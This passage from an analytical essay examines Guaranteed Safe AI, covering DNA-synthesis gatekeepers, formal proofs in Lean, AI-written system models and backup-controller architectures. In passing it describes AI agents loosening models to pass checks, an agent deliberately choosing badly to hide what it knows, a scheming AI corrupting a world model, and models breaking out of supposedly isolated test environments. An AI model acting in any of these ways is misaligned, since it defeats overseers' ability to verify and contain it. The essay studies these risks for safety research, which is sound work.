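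### Three specifications for a DNA synthesiser

The sharpest dispute over GS AI and biology concerns machines that make DNA to order. Medical research depends on them, but someone could also use one to make a dangerous virus. If an AI designs the DNA, a gatekeeper could check the design before it reaches the machine. People disagree about whether such a gatekeeper is possible, partly because they have different specifications in mind.

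In the most demanding example, from Dalrymple and colleagues, a gatekeeper would reject any sequence that could help to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances harmful to health, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. This would need a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". Dickson replies that nobody has such a model. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. He mentions a 2022 simulation that followed a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and simulating all of them for one year would take nearly a billion billion times as much computation, even if each were as simple as that one.

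Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agrees that simulating a viral infection is hopeless if the aim is to know how many times a particular person will cough. It proposes a narrower question, whether the virus can get into a human cell at all. For each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, one would model whether the two can interact in a way that lets the virus in. If no pair can, the virus cannot infect anyone. Suppose a virus codes for 30 proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds on their surface. One would then have to model 90,000 pairs, each within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, which is a large but finite task that doesn't require simulating a patient.

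The cell-entry test is a sound over-approximation of danger if the list of ways into a cell is complete, which is a biological claim that a proof cannot establish. The test is also imprecise. Many gene therapies work by getting into human cells, so it would reject them along with the viruses. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues wrote requires both rejecting what is harmful and accepting what is beneficial. A cautious test can do the first, but the second requires telling beneficial from harmful.

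Ammann would recover some precision by preparing for the sequences that fail. Scientists would look for an antibody against each suspicious protein, store the recipe, and arrange to make the antibody wherever patients need it. The gatekeeper would then refuse only the sequences for which no antibody exists, and a monitoring system would watch for the rest in the environment. She concedes that this is too hard for now. It would also require the antibody to work in a sick person, in time and at a tolerable dose, so the model would again have to include part of the body that the cell-entry test had removed.

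Omohundro, writing in a comment under Ammann's post, says that he and Tegmark never proposed that a machine should judge which sequences are safe. They assume an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. The gatekeeper lets the machine make a sequence only if it is on the list:

made(*x*) ⇒ *x* ∈ *L*

Here *x* is any sequence and *L* is the list. The check is a lookup and needs no biology. The remaining task is to show that the machine makes only what the gatekeeper has approved, even if someone tampers with it. Omohundro says that proofs against physical attack go beyond current common practice, but the problem concerns locks, chips and software, where engineers have existing work to build on.

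| What the gatekeeper checks | What somebody has to model | What it refuses without need |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence is harmless to humans | Human bodies over years | Little, if the model is good |
| The virus cannot enter a human cell | Contact between viral proteins and the cell surface | Many gene therapies and some drugs |
| The sequence is on an approved list | The machine and its gatekeeper | Everything new |

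The smaller claims further down the table are more feasible to prove. Dickson is right about harmlessness, but his argument about simulated bodies does not apply to the approved list. The list still depends on the board's medical judgement. If the board approves a harmful sequence by mistake, the gatekeeper will let it through every time, with a valid proof.

Hatfield-Dodds remains unpersuaded. In a comment on the post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible, and said he would love to see a demonstration project that might make him lose his bet. The approved list is sound and allows plenty of useful work, but it is closer to a password check than to a model of the world, and he already accepts formal methods for narrow jobs of that kind. The cell-entry test would be a real counterexample if somebody built it and showed that it still lets useful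 sequences through.

### How far calculation from physics reaches

Modellers could avoid fitting models to patients if they could calculate biology and chemistry from the laws of physics. The Open Agency Architecture would have started from quantum chemistry, but the commenter on Kolly and Segerie's explanation who had years of experience simulating it thought even this was far too ambitious. The commenter wrote that researchers cannot reliably predict whether a given material will be a superconductor, one that conducts electricity without resistance. Calculating how quantum mechanics affects the motion of atomic nuclei in a cube one nanometre wide can take hundreds of processor cores several days.

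The laws of quantum mechanics are well known, but an exact description of *n* particles, each with two possible states, can need 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, which work very well for many substances but badly for others, such as superconductors.

An approximation could still support a guarantee if someone had proved a bound on its error. In practice, chemists mostly learn how far to trust a method by comparing its results with experiments or with more computationally intensive calculations. These comparisons are good evidence for similar substances, but they don't provide the error bound needed for a proof about a substance unlike any of those tested.

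Ammann's cell-entry test has the same problem. Her patch of membrane contains some 300,000 of the commenter's cubes, even counting only a layer ten nanometres thick. Biologists make protein simulations feasible by leaving out most quantum effects, but a verifier would need a bound on the simulation's error.

Another reader replied that a powerful AI would build a specialised predictor, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold for protein shapes, rather than try to reason its way through quantum chemistry. Its predictions may well be excellent, but, like the table-tennis simulation, they could not support a proof without a certified limit on their error.

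The commenter's deeper worry was that an AI's designs might depend on physics that its checkers model poorly. People want a very capable AI because it may find useful things that they would miss. It might, for example, design a tiny machine whose behaviour depends on weak forces that the usual approximations handle badly. Unless the checkers calculated those forces at least as accurately as the design requires, their approval or rejection would have little to do with how the machine behaves.

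### When the model lacks the answer

In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes cooled mercury to within a few degrees of absolute zero and found that its electrical resistance vanished. No theory had predicted this, and physicists could not explain it until 1957. A world model built in 1910 could not have included superconductivity, however carefully its makers checked it. Open-ended research aims for such discoveries, so the more it succeeds, the more often an AI doing it will act where its world model is wrong.

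Many discoveries are less radical, and mathematics is the clearest example. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI that can only interact with a theorem prover and add proved facts to a library. Its theorems may surprise mathematicians, but the rules for checking proofs stay the same. The AI does not need a world model for its theorems to be right, although people may still do something dangerous with them.

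A new chemical compound lies between these cases. Nobody has made it before, but it obeys known laws, some of which limit how much energy it can release. One gram of chemicals, including any oxygen they react with, cannot release more than about 25 kilojoules, less than it takes to boil a cup of water. A laboratory that lets an AI experiment with one gram at a time behind a strong shield is therefore safe from explosions, even if the AI invents a compound no chemist would have expected.

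This limit assumes that the reactions are chemical. A physicist in 1937 might have used uranium's slow radioactive decay to set an upper limit on the energy a gram could release in a day. That limit would have been wrong, because late in 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, which can release about three million times as much energy from a gram as any chemical reaction. Limits on quantity also don't protect against something that multiplies, such as a virus.

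Ammann says GS AI is meant for systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone, but she includes research management among the domains that suit it. A verifier could check that an AI schedules instruments properly, keeps incompatible chemicals apart and never orders more than the storeroom may hold, since these rules don't depend on what the experiments will find.

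Omohundro claims that any problem people want solved can be solved just as well by an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs. This may work for a researcher who wants a molecule that fits a given target, to the extent that we can reliably model the fit. It does not work for a request to find something important that nobody has thought of, because the person asking cannot yet write down what would count as an answer.

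### Keeping several theories in play

An AI can assign probabilities to many theories instead of relying on one model. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how this would work, drawing on research by their co-author Yoshua Bengio. The AI estimates *P*(*T* | *D*), the probability of theory *T* given the data *D*, and revises it as experimental results come in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) develops the idea further, proposing a "Scientist AI" that produces theories to explain observations, answers questions about them, and has no goals of its own.

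Suppose chemists make a new compound and want to know whether it is safe to heat. They start with three theories, then heat 10 grams of it 50 times without incident.

| Theory | Probability before the tests | Probability after the tests |
|---|---|---|
| It never explodes | 49.5% | 97.5% |
| It explodes in one heating out of ten | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| It explodes only in batches above one kilogram | 1% | 2.0% |

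A cautious gatekeeper might refuse any step if some theory with a probability above 1% gives that step more than a 1% chance of causing an explosion. It would now let the chemists heat another 10 grams, because the probability of the only theory that predicts danger there has dropped to 0.5%. It would still refuse a two-kilogram batch, because the tests were too small to count against the theory about large batches, which has become slightly more probable.

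The method succeeded where a single best model could not, but only because somebody had listed the theory about large batches. Without it, the estimated risk of heating two kilograms under the remaining two theories would be about 0.05%, and the gatekeeper would approve. Ammann suggests using AI to search the literature for theories, but a theory that explains a real discovery may not be there yet.

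The chemists could reserve some probability for "something else", meaning a theory not on their list. If that theory can predict anything at all, it always fits the tests so far and always allows an explosion next time. With 1% set aside for it, the rule would forbid every heating, including a repeat of the last one. The chemists therefore have to state the worst that "something else" could do, and for that they again need outer limits like the 25 kilojoules per gram.

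Computation is another difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues say that exact updating over all theories is usually infeasible, and they suggest two approximations. A neural network can learn to propose theories roughly in proportion to their probability, or a program can track many candidate theories at once and drop those that fit badly. Both should approach the right answer as computing time grows. But Ammann notes that at any given moment the search may have missed a probable theory, and the resulting figure will then be wrong with no indication of the error.

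### Staying within the tested range

Dalrymple and colleagues require a system to stay within the conditions where its theories hold. The diabetes simulator shows that this requirement can be concrete. A controller tested on single meals would be allowed to act for one meal, and a patient about to go for a run would have to switch it off.

The tested range is not always clear. Splitting each of the simulator's 26 parameters into a high half and a low half gives 67 million combinations, and 300 virtual patients can cover at most 300 of them. Many of the others never occur in real people, because the parameters depend on one another. Still, a patient can have an ordinary value for every parameter and a combination of values unlike anyone's in the data.

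The rule restricts research, because an experiment worth doing is often one that nobody has done. A laboratory can extend the range in small steps. The chemists might double the batch each time, from 10 grams to 20 and so on. If the compound explodes only above one kilogram, they will find out on the seventh doubling, with 1.28 kilograms, and not in a factory with a tonne. No proof covers a step before they take it. The procedure relies on each step being small enough for the shield to contain whatever goes wrong, which is a reasonable assumption for a compound that explodes but much less so for an organism that might spread.

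New versions of the diabetes simulator came from people finding where the simulation differed from real patients and working out what was missing. They then trusted the new version a little further than the old one.

### Letting people run the experiments

The quantum chemist who objected to Kolly and Segerie also proposed keeping the AI out of the laboratory. The AI would supply recipes, each with a description of what it should do, a best guess at its effect on society, and the reasons for thinking that effect would be good. People would carry out the experiments under strict security, using equipment cut off from outside networks. Later, certified AI systems could check one another's proposals.

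This guards well against accidents, because a person can read a recipe and refuse it, and a sealed laboratory limits the damage even from surprises nobody predicted. It is weaker against an AI that means harm. GS AI was attractive because its guarantee would hold without trust in the AI, whereas the commenter assumes that an AI trained to share society's goals would not lie about a recipe. A recipe also carries thousands of bits, far more than the 30 or so at which Ammann's information limit stopped working.

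Even if no tool could solve the quantum behaviour of materials, an AI with enough experimental results to learn from could arrive at a material that works for reasons neither it nor its checkers can calculate. Kamerlingh Onnes found superconductivity by cooling mercury and measuring it, 46 years before anyone could explain it. The commenter was confident that, without such a tool, no AI could invent anything too strange for people to check, but this confuses finding a material with predicting its behaviour.

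People can still check such a material by making a little of it, measuring it, and using the result as data. A biosafety board could likewise add sequences to its approved list one at a time, after trials. The list would grow no faster than people can do experiments, which usually take years for a medicine.

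## Whether AI can build the models people cannot

Experiments are slow, and nobody is going to write a model of an economy by hand. Advocates of GS AI have always counted on AI to do much of this work, which consists of several different jobs. In the bathtub example, one job is to prove that 14 minutes at 12 litres a minute stays under 180 litres. Another is to write a model stating that the tap delivers between 8 and 12 litres a minute. A third is to find out whether the pipe really can't carry more than 12.

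Dickson granted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs, but he saw much less evidence that it would help with models and specifications, where he thought the greatest difficulties lay. He argued that even AI as good as human experts would change little, because experts had already spent millions of hours on physics, biology and brain scanning without producing the models that GS AI needs. He thought superintelligent AI might do better but would come too late. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* predicted that people writing models would soon have AI assistants like those programmers already had, which would draft parts of a model on request and suggest changes. She did not want to automate the work fully, because a mistaken or scheming AI could then introduce errors into the model.

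### Thirteen million lines that nobody has to read

Early in 2025, Ammann noted that the best success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In August 2026, a team of AI agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language whose checker tests every logical step. Anthropic, which ran the project, reports that it took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. Mathematicians had expected such a proof to take years. In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents under human direction wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. They found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record.

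Dickson's forecast about proofs was therefore right, and if anything too cautious. The successes also show why proofs are a special case. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the goal, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The agents wrote about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before any agent tried to prove it, and caught several false ones. Had they missed one, Lean would have rejected any attempted proof of it, so the mistake would only have wasted time.

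A statement in a world model has no such protection, because the checker accepts assumptions such as "The tap delivers at most 12 litres a minute" without proof. People therefore have to read the model, though not the proof. Someone who read one line a second for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need nearly two years to read the Fermat proof and six to read the classification. A world model of that length would be too long for people to audit. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis acknowledges that as proving gets easier, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which are the parts people have to audit.

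Even the proof checker needs some trust. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) describes a short, nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text gave different answers depending on whether Lean evaluated its logical definition or ran the compiled code. This mismatch was enough to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. The fake proof needed an extra axiom telling Lean to trust the compiled code. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and independent checkers confirmed it. But a gatekeeper that receives proofs from a hostile AI would have to reject any proof that uses such extra axioms.

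Another result from September 2026 shows that a proof can be correct about a model without establishing where the model stops matching reality. As Quanta Magazine reported, 10,000 AI agents directed by mathematicians at OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", and Lean has checked the proof. In a blow-up, the equations predict that something such as the fluid's speed grows without limit. Real water will not do this, because it consists of molecules, and the equations, which treat it as continuous, stop describing it well before that point. Working out where they stop being a good model of water still takes physics.

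### Models of software

AI has made more progress in writing formal models of software than of any other domain. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave four leading language models of mid-2025 the source code of real systems and asked for a model of each system in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps between them. They then recorded the real systems running and tested how many of the recorded kinds of action each TLA+ model could reproduce.

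All four language models reproduced at least 80% of the actions of a *spinlock*, a small program that makes one process wait until another has finished. The other test case in the main results was Etcd Raft, which has about ten times as much code and lets several servers keep identical records even if some of them crash. Only one of the language models produced anything that would run for Etcd Raft, and its version reproduced 8% of the actions. A method that translated the code statement by statement raised this to 15%. Some attempts copied textbook models and left out what was peculiar to the system. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) adds that a well-formed specification can still describe the wrong behaviour, for instance because one of its conditions is too weak.

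Ten months later, *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) described a much-improved successor to the translation method. Its agents had modelled 48 systems without human help, including Etcd and the database MongoDB, and found 249 bugs. The researchers reproduced every bug in the real code and had reported 89 to the developers, who had so far confirmed 68.

Specula succeeds partly because it checks its agents' work. An agent told to make a model fit the recordings may loosen the model until it allows anything. Specula therefore also searches the model for states that should be impossible, and a model that allows anything will contain many of them. When the search finds such a state, the cause may be a mistake in the model, a mistake in the rule that forbids the state, or a genuine bug. The agents try to trigger the problem in the real program to find out which.

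Specula's agents also write the rules. The textbook rule is that a database confirms an entry only when most of its servers have it on disk. The agents worked out from the code's history that MongoDB's developers had deliberately allowed it to be set to confirm entries held only in memory, because that is faster, and they wrote a weaker rule to match. This is impressive work, but the weaker rule reflects what the developers intended. A hospital that assumes a confirmed entry will survive a power cut needs the stronger rule, and the agents could not learn that from the code.

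Dickson did not expect anything like this before superintelligence. Ammann did, but she wanted a human author involved, and Specula works without one. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) records how quickly expectations changed. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, cancelled a competition for teams to train specialised AI because he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The competition's £18 million went into the modelling tools instead.

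A Specula model is still not a sound world model. Checking it against recordings shows that it allows what happened in those runs. If the agents left out some behaviour that never occurred in a recording, no test would reveal the gap. This hardly matters for finding bugs, since each bug found is real, but a guarantee requires a model that has missed nothing.

That assurance is within reach for software because a program, unlike a river or a voter, has source code that specifies what it does, apart from faults in the hardware and the compiler. People or machines can therefore prove that a model allows everything the code can do, as seL4's developers did for their kernel. Checking whether the model is true becomes a search for a proof, which AI is good at.

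### Models of physical things

Results are weaker when AI has to model a real-world system instead of source code. *Simulation Code Generation for Fluid Systems using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could write simulators of pipe networks. None of them wrote a valid program in Modelica, an engineering language, when asked for a complete file. Their Python programs were valid much more often, but the simulated flows were still inaccurate. The paper attributes the failures to a fundamental inability to reason about physical laws, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. One of the best performers in Python failed almost completely in Modelica, so some of the failures were probably due to the models having seen little Modelica in training.

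In robotics, AI-built models can be tested against the real world. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 system in which a language model writes simulated tasks for training robots. The generated code ran without errors for 64% to 96% of the tasks, depending on the model and the prompt. Robot controllers trained on the resulting data then succeeded 44% of the time on eight real tasks, with no real-world practice. This is a respectable start for the robots, but it is very weak evidence that the simulators were sound, because code can run without errors and still get friction wrong.

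A simulator that is right most of the time is also less useful for planning than its accuracy suggests. *Agent2World* (2025) compared methods of generating simulators as code. Some methods predicted the next state almost equally well, scoring 0.917 and 0.914 in one group of environments, but their simulators differed considerably in how much they helped a planner. This is probably because planners tend to seek out states that look good only because the simulator is wrong about them.

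Developers can also skip the code and have a language model predict directly what will happen. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models this way and reports that they succeeded on 53% of the items in which an action failed or was blocked, but on only 16% of those in which it went through. The four models that were strongest on blocked actions, among them GPT-6 Astra, reached 83–94% on those and 19–45% on the rest. It is easier to predict that an action will fail than to describe what happens when it succeeds, which is mostly what a safety specification has to cover.

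*G-Sim* (2025) warns that errors in such direct predictions compound as a simulation runs on. Written code has the advantage that people can inspect, replay and independently verify it, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out, but this requires a competent inspector. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model judged whether generated planning models contained errors of meaning and was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, as shown by the agents that caught false theorems in the work on Fermat's Last Theorem. People who inspect a simulation by watching it run may also do badly. *WorldCoder-Bench* (2026), which tested nine leading models on writing interactive 3D worlds, describes a gap between worlds that look plausible and worlds that behave correctly.

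### Simulated people

Nobody can write equations for a person, so researchers have trained networks to imitate people. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on more than ten million choices made by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data.

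Critics have tested Centaur further from that data. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions of several tasks with an order to choose option A. Centaur often still gave the answer that would have been correct in the original task, which suggests that it had learned patterns in the answers and made little use of the question. Another group, led by Sabrina Namazova, had Centaur simulate whole experiments by itself. In the original tests, it had predicted each choice after seeing the same person's earlier ones. Without a real person's choices to follow, its behaviour drifted away from what people do. A world model has to simulate events before they happen, so the second test is the relevant one.

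To simulate particular individuals, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched the person's real answers 69% of the time. When the people took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81% of the time, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This is an impressive result for polling, but a survey is an easy test because nobody is trying to persuade the respondents of anything.

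Suppose an AI company has an excellent simulator of how far a message will shift a reader's opinion. The simulator predicts a single number, say 6 points, but a verifier needs a limit on the shift. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* can derive a limit from any predictor, however opaque. The company tests the simulator on 999 readers, sorts the errors by size, and finds that the 990th smallest is 12 points. A new reader's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the enlarged ranking. It exceeds 12 points only if it lands in one of the last ten places, which has a 1% chance. So the shift will be between −6 and 18 points with a probability of at least 99%.

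This is a theorem about a black box, and it is good enough for many purposes. But as with the control engineers' random samples, the new case has to come from the same source as the old ones. If an AI chooses the message, it can pick one that affects people in a way the 999 tests didn't cover, and the equal chances no longer hold. The 1% is also an average over readers. Among 100 million users, it allows a million errors of more than 12 points, with no limit on their size, and all of them may affect the loneliest users.

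A verifier could also prove something about the simulator itself, for instance that it never predicts a shift of more than 40 points for any message. The proof would cover only the simulator's predictions, so a real person could shift by 70 points without contradicting it.

### Does a dangerous AI imply a world that can be modelled?

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only in a world that can be modelled. Their argument assumes that the danger comes from reliable planning, that reliable planning needs an accurate model, and that somebody can write this model in a form a verifier can use.

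Some dangers don't require reliable planning. An AI that fails 99% of the time when it tries to break into a computer still has a 63% chance of getting in at least once in a hundred tries, if the attempts are independent and failing doesn't stop it from trying again. Laboratory accidents happen without any plan. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, were discussing scenarios in which an AI deliberately takes control, and their premise is plausible there.

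The second premise has support from a 2025 proof by Jonathan Richens, whose work on harm came up earlier, and other colleagues. They showed that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals with many steps must have learned a model of its surroundings, and that an observer can recover the model from its choices. A thermostat can keep a room warm without any model of the weather because it pursues only a single goal. To see how the model is recovered, suppose an agent pulls a lever 100 times and can aim for it to open a door either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the agent switches from the second aim to the first when *k* rises to about 30, it is behaving as though the lever works about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state and action gives a table of probabilities, which is more accurate the more capable the agent is.

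This result is the argument's best support because it also supports the third premise, by providing both a model and a way to write it down. It holds only for environments that have a finite number of states and that the agent can fully observe, which are far simpler than a country. It also assumes that the agent does its best on every goal it receives. An agent trying to hide what it knew about the door could choose badly on purpose, which would make the table wrong.

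Even an honest table might not help a verifier, because a guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while a harmful plan needs only one that works. A saboteur trying to black out Spain might have needed to know only that rising voltage makes generators disconnect. To rule out a blackout, the grid operator needed to know the protection settings of every power plant. The saboteur can also choose to act where the system is predictable and avoid the parts they don't understand.

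The best reply is that the defender has choices too. A gatekeeper only has to foresee the effects of the outputs it lets through, not everything an AI might do, and it can reject any plan whose effects it can't predict. It also needs less detail than a saboteur, who has to know how the grid will respond, while the gatekeeper only needs an outer limit on the voltage. I think this reply succeeds, but it shows only that people can bound the effects of some plans in some places, not that the world can be modelled wherever AI is dangerous.

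It also leaves open who would write the model. People have least reason to trust the AI that knows the most about how to bring down a grid. They can safely let it write proofs, because Lean will reject invalid ones. But if it writes the model and leaves out the protection settings of a few power plants, Lean will still accept a proof that a plan is safe when the plan would make those plants disconnect.

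## Restricting deployment to what can be modelled

An AI that can do nothing except run the pumps of a waterworks needs a model of the pumps, the pipes and the demand for water, but not of unrelated things such as elections. Proponents of GS AI rely on this kind of restriction wherever they can't model the wider world. They limit where the AI may run, what it can affect and for how long, and they prepare for the model being wrong.

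### Making the problem smaller

An *operating domain* is the set of stated conditions under which a system may run and its guarantee is meant to hold. For a driverless lorry, the conditions might be a dry motorway in daylight, which lets the modeller leave out ice, darkness and cyclists. However, something must detect when the conditions end, and the lorry must be able to leave the domain safely. If hail starts between two exits, the lorry may need a minute or two to reach the hard shoulder, so the model also has to cover driving in hail for that long.

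A gatekeeper limits what the AI can affect. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (ARIA, 2024), the original thesis of the British research programme, describes the gatekeeper as an AI that would "fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another AI agent. ARIA (2025) describes it more modestly, as a formal world model and safety specification for one application, combined with machine-learning components that propose policies and generate the guarantees.

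With a gatekeeper, engineers also don't need to prove anything about the neural network that produced the output. In the discussion under Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, Omohundro gives an example of why such proofs can be hard. Suppose *x* lies between 0 and 1, and a program calculates the possible range of *x* − *x* by treating the two terms separately. It gets −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Another commenter warned that across a large language model such errors would grow until the bounds were useless. Omohundro replied that the AI can work out its answer by any method, as long as it provides a simple program or plan and a proof that the program or plan is safe.

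All this assumes that the AI can affect the world only through the channel the gatekeeper checks. In 2026, AI companies tested their models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to be isolated but were connected to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. A gatekeeper on the intended channel would not have checked anything the models sent over that connection.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI for a limited time. When the approval expires, the system has to pass a new check; otherwise, operations stop or switch to a safe mode. Short periods help because uncertainty grows with time. In the bathtub model, the range of possible volumes widens every minute, but each measurement of the water shrinks it back to zero. The next proof has to be ready before the current approval runs out, and stopping has to be safe.

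Frequent checks give less protection against errors in the model itself. If each check only repeats the calculation, the system is as likely to run into a model error over a hundred short periods as over one long period of the same total length. To reduce that risk, each check has to compare the model's predictions with what happened.

### Verifying only the ability to recover

Ammann's example of how these devices can work together is the *black-box simplex architecture*. It has an advanced controller, which may be a neural network that nobody understands, and a simple *baseline* controller as a backup. Engineers prove that the system always stays in states where the backup could still keep it safe, instead of trying to prove that the advanced controller is safe.

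Let *S* be the set of safe states. Let *R* be the set of *recoverable* states, those from which everything the model allows stays within *S* once the backup is in charge. If the system is in state *s* and the advanced controller proposes action *a*, let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that the model allows one step later. The advanced controller may go ahead only if

*N*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ *R*

which means that every one of those states is recoverable. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, while the system is still in *R*.

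In the bathtub, *S* contains every volume up to 180 litres. Suppose the backup closes the tap, but the valve takes up to a minute to shut, during which another 12 litres can flow in. With the tap open, the tub is then recoverable up to 168 litres, so the AI may keep the tap open for another minute if the tub now holds at most 156 litres.

If the tap really delivers 10 litres a minute, the AI keeps control at 150 litres. The next reading is 160, so the backup closes the tap, and the tub ends up with at most 170 litres. With the same slow valve, an AI that had to submit its whole plan in advance could have run the tap for only 14 minutes, leaving at most 150 litres in the tub. The step-by-step check allows a fuller bath because it measures the water already in the tub instead of assuming the worst case.

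The proof starts from an empty tub, which is recoverable. Every minute that the check allows ends in a recoverable state, and if the check refuses, the backup starts from a recoverable state, so the tub never holds more than 180 litres. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI makes its decisions. Mobileye's proof about keeping a safe distance has the same structure, with the car's "proper response" as the backup. If handing over control takes a minute, the check has to look two minutes ahead, and the threshold drops to 144 litres. Ammann likewise gives two time steps as the minimum.

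The design still needs a world model, but only for the next few minutes. It also needs an accurate gauge, a working valve and a safe state to return to. If the gauge reads five litres low, the AI may keep control with 161 litres in the tub, and the final volume can reach 185.

The safe fallback state for a bath is a closed tap, and for many machines it is standing still. A ventilator has no such state because switching it off kills the patient, so its backup has to be a second ventilator. Some actions, such as publishing a rumour or releasing an organism, cannot be undone. A backup controller can stop a chatbot from sending another message, but it cannot make the reader forget the last one.

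### When the environment departs from the model

Suppose a new tap delivers 13 litres a minute, while the model still sets the maximum at 12. The AI keeps control at 156 litres, the next reading is 169, and the backup closes the tap too late to keep the water below 182 litres. A runtime monitor prevents this by calling the backup after the first minute, when it measures 13 litres, more than the model allows. The tub doesn't overflow, but it ends up with at most 26 litres, too little for a bath.

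Suppose the old tap behaves normally until the tub holds 156 litres, when a surge in the mains raises the flow to 16 litres a minute. A minute later the tub holds 172 litres. The monitor detects this and the backup acts immediately, but another 16 litres can come in while the valve shuts, taking the tub 8 litres over its limit. A threshold of 148 litres would have prevented that, but to choose it, an engineer would have had to foresee a surge of up to 16 litres a minute, which is again an outer limit in a model.

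A monitor therefore helps with errors that show up in its measurements while the backup still has time to act. A monitor that measures only volume won't detect scalding water. An AI that searches for the best-scoring plan may also find one in which the model's error shows up only at the last moment, as the surge did.

The backup can contain the same error as the main model, as in the Spanish blackout, where the grid's automatic defences were suited to a power shortage rather than excess voltage. Ammann's 2026 thesis proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one system, which would at least force engineers to write down the assumptions behind all three.

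### The dilemma about closed domains

Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the GS AI paper was drafted and turned down an offer of coauthorship. He has complained that advocates cite closed domains to show that GS AI is feasible and general AI to show that it is important, though he grants that these are often different advocates.

Ammann accepts the argument's first premise, that useful guarantees are available only in domains people understand well. The second premise is that the danger comes from general AI, which can talk to anybody, write software and run research. If an AI confined to a closed domain is not dangerous, GS AI offers guarantees only for the systems that least need them, and not for general AI.

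The argument is weak where it claims that an AI in a closed domain is not dangerous. A general system that could design a pathogen or deceive its operators may also be the best one available for balancing a power grid. Giving it only that job would not remove its other abilities, and without a gatekeeper it could use its access to the grid for anything it was capable of. Ammann has such systems in mind, targeting AI that could greatly increase the harm a rogue actor can do or that might copy itself to other computers.

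The dilemma returns, though, as soon as somebody else runs the same AI without a gatekeeper. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that restricting AI to producing verified tools is uncompetitive, because machine learning will do better than explicit software at some tasks and people will want those tasks done. The restriction is also unstable, because a user can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that asks it which action would be best, carries out the answer and repeats.

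Omohundro accepts that the conversion is easy. He thinks the problem would be simpler if powerful AI needed trillion-dollar data centres, which governments can regulate, but he fears that models small enough to run on a phone may soon be capable of serious harm. He concludes that society has to protect everything such models might attack, which is a much larger project than putting gatekeepers on a few AI systems.

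### How much work is left

Nobody has given a figure for the share of economically valuable work that GS AI could cover. In a comment on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post, another reader wrote that requiring proofs for every potentially dangerous application would almost certainly be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification.

Hatfield-Dodds challenged advocates to write a world model and a specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on genetic changes that spread through wild populations. A list of approved sequences would block unsafe outcomes but also Esvelt's research, which consists of making things that are not on any such list. The exercise also illustrates Hatfield-Dodds's wider point that safety depends on the whole system, including the people and institutions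 around a machine. For example, a gatekeeper could certify every command to the laboratory's equipment without stopping a technician from carrying something dangerous out in a bag.

Ammann expects the narrow applications to have a large combined value. Each would need its own model and specification, but people could build hundreds of them with the same tools and working methods. In her thesis, she looks for problems where a mature solution would be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. A hundred applications worth £300 million each would total £30 billion a year, about 1% of British GDP. That would be a great success for a research programme, but these applications would still cover only a small part of the economy.

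Separately verified applications can also interfere with one another. Suppose one AI schedules the charging of a company's electric lorries, with a proof that assumes electricity is always available, and another balances the grid, with a proof that assumes companies choose their charging times independently. If a hundred companies use the same scheduling AI and it picks the same cheap hour for all of them, the second assumption fails, and the first may then fail too. Somebody has to check each model's assumptions against the behaviour the others permit.

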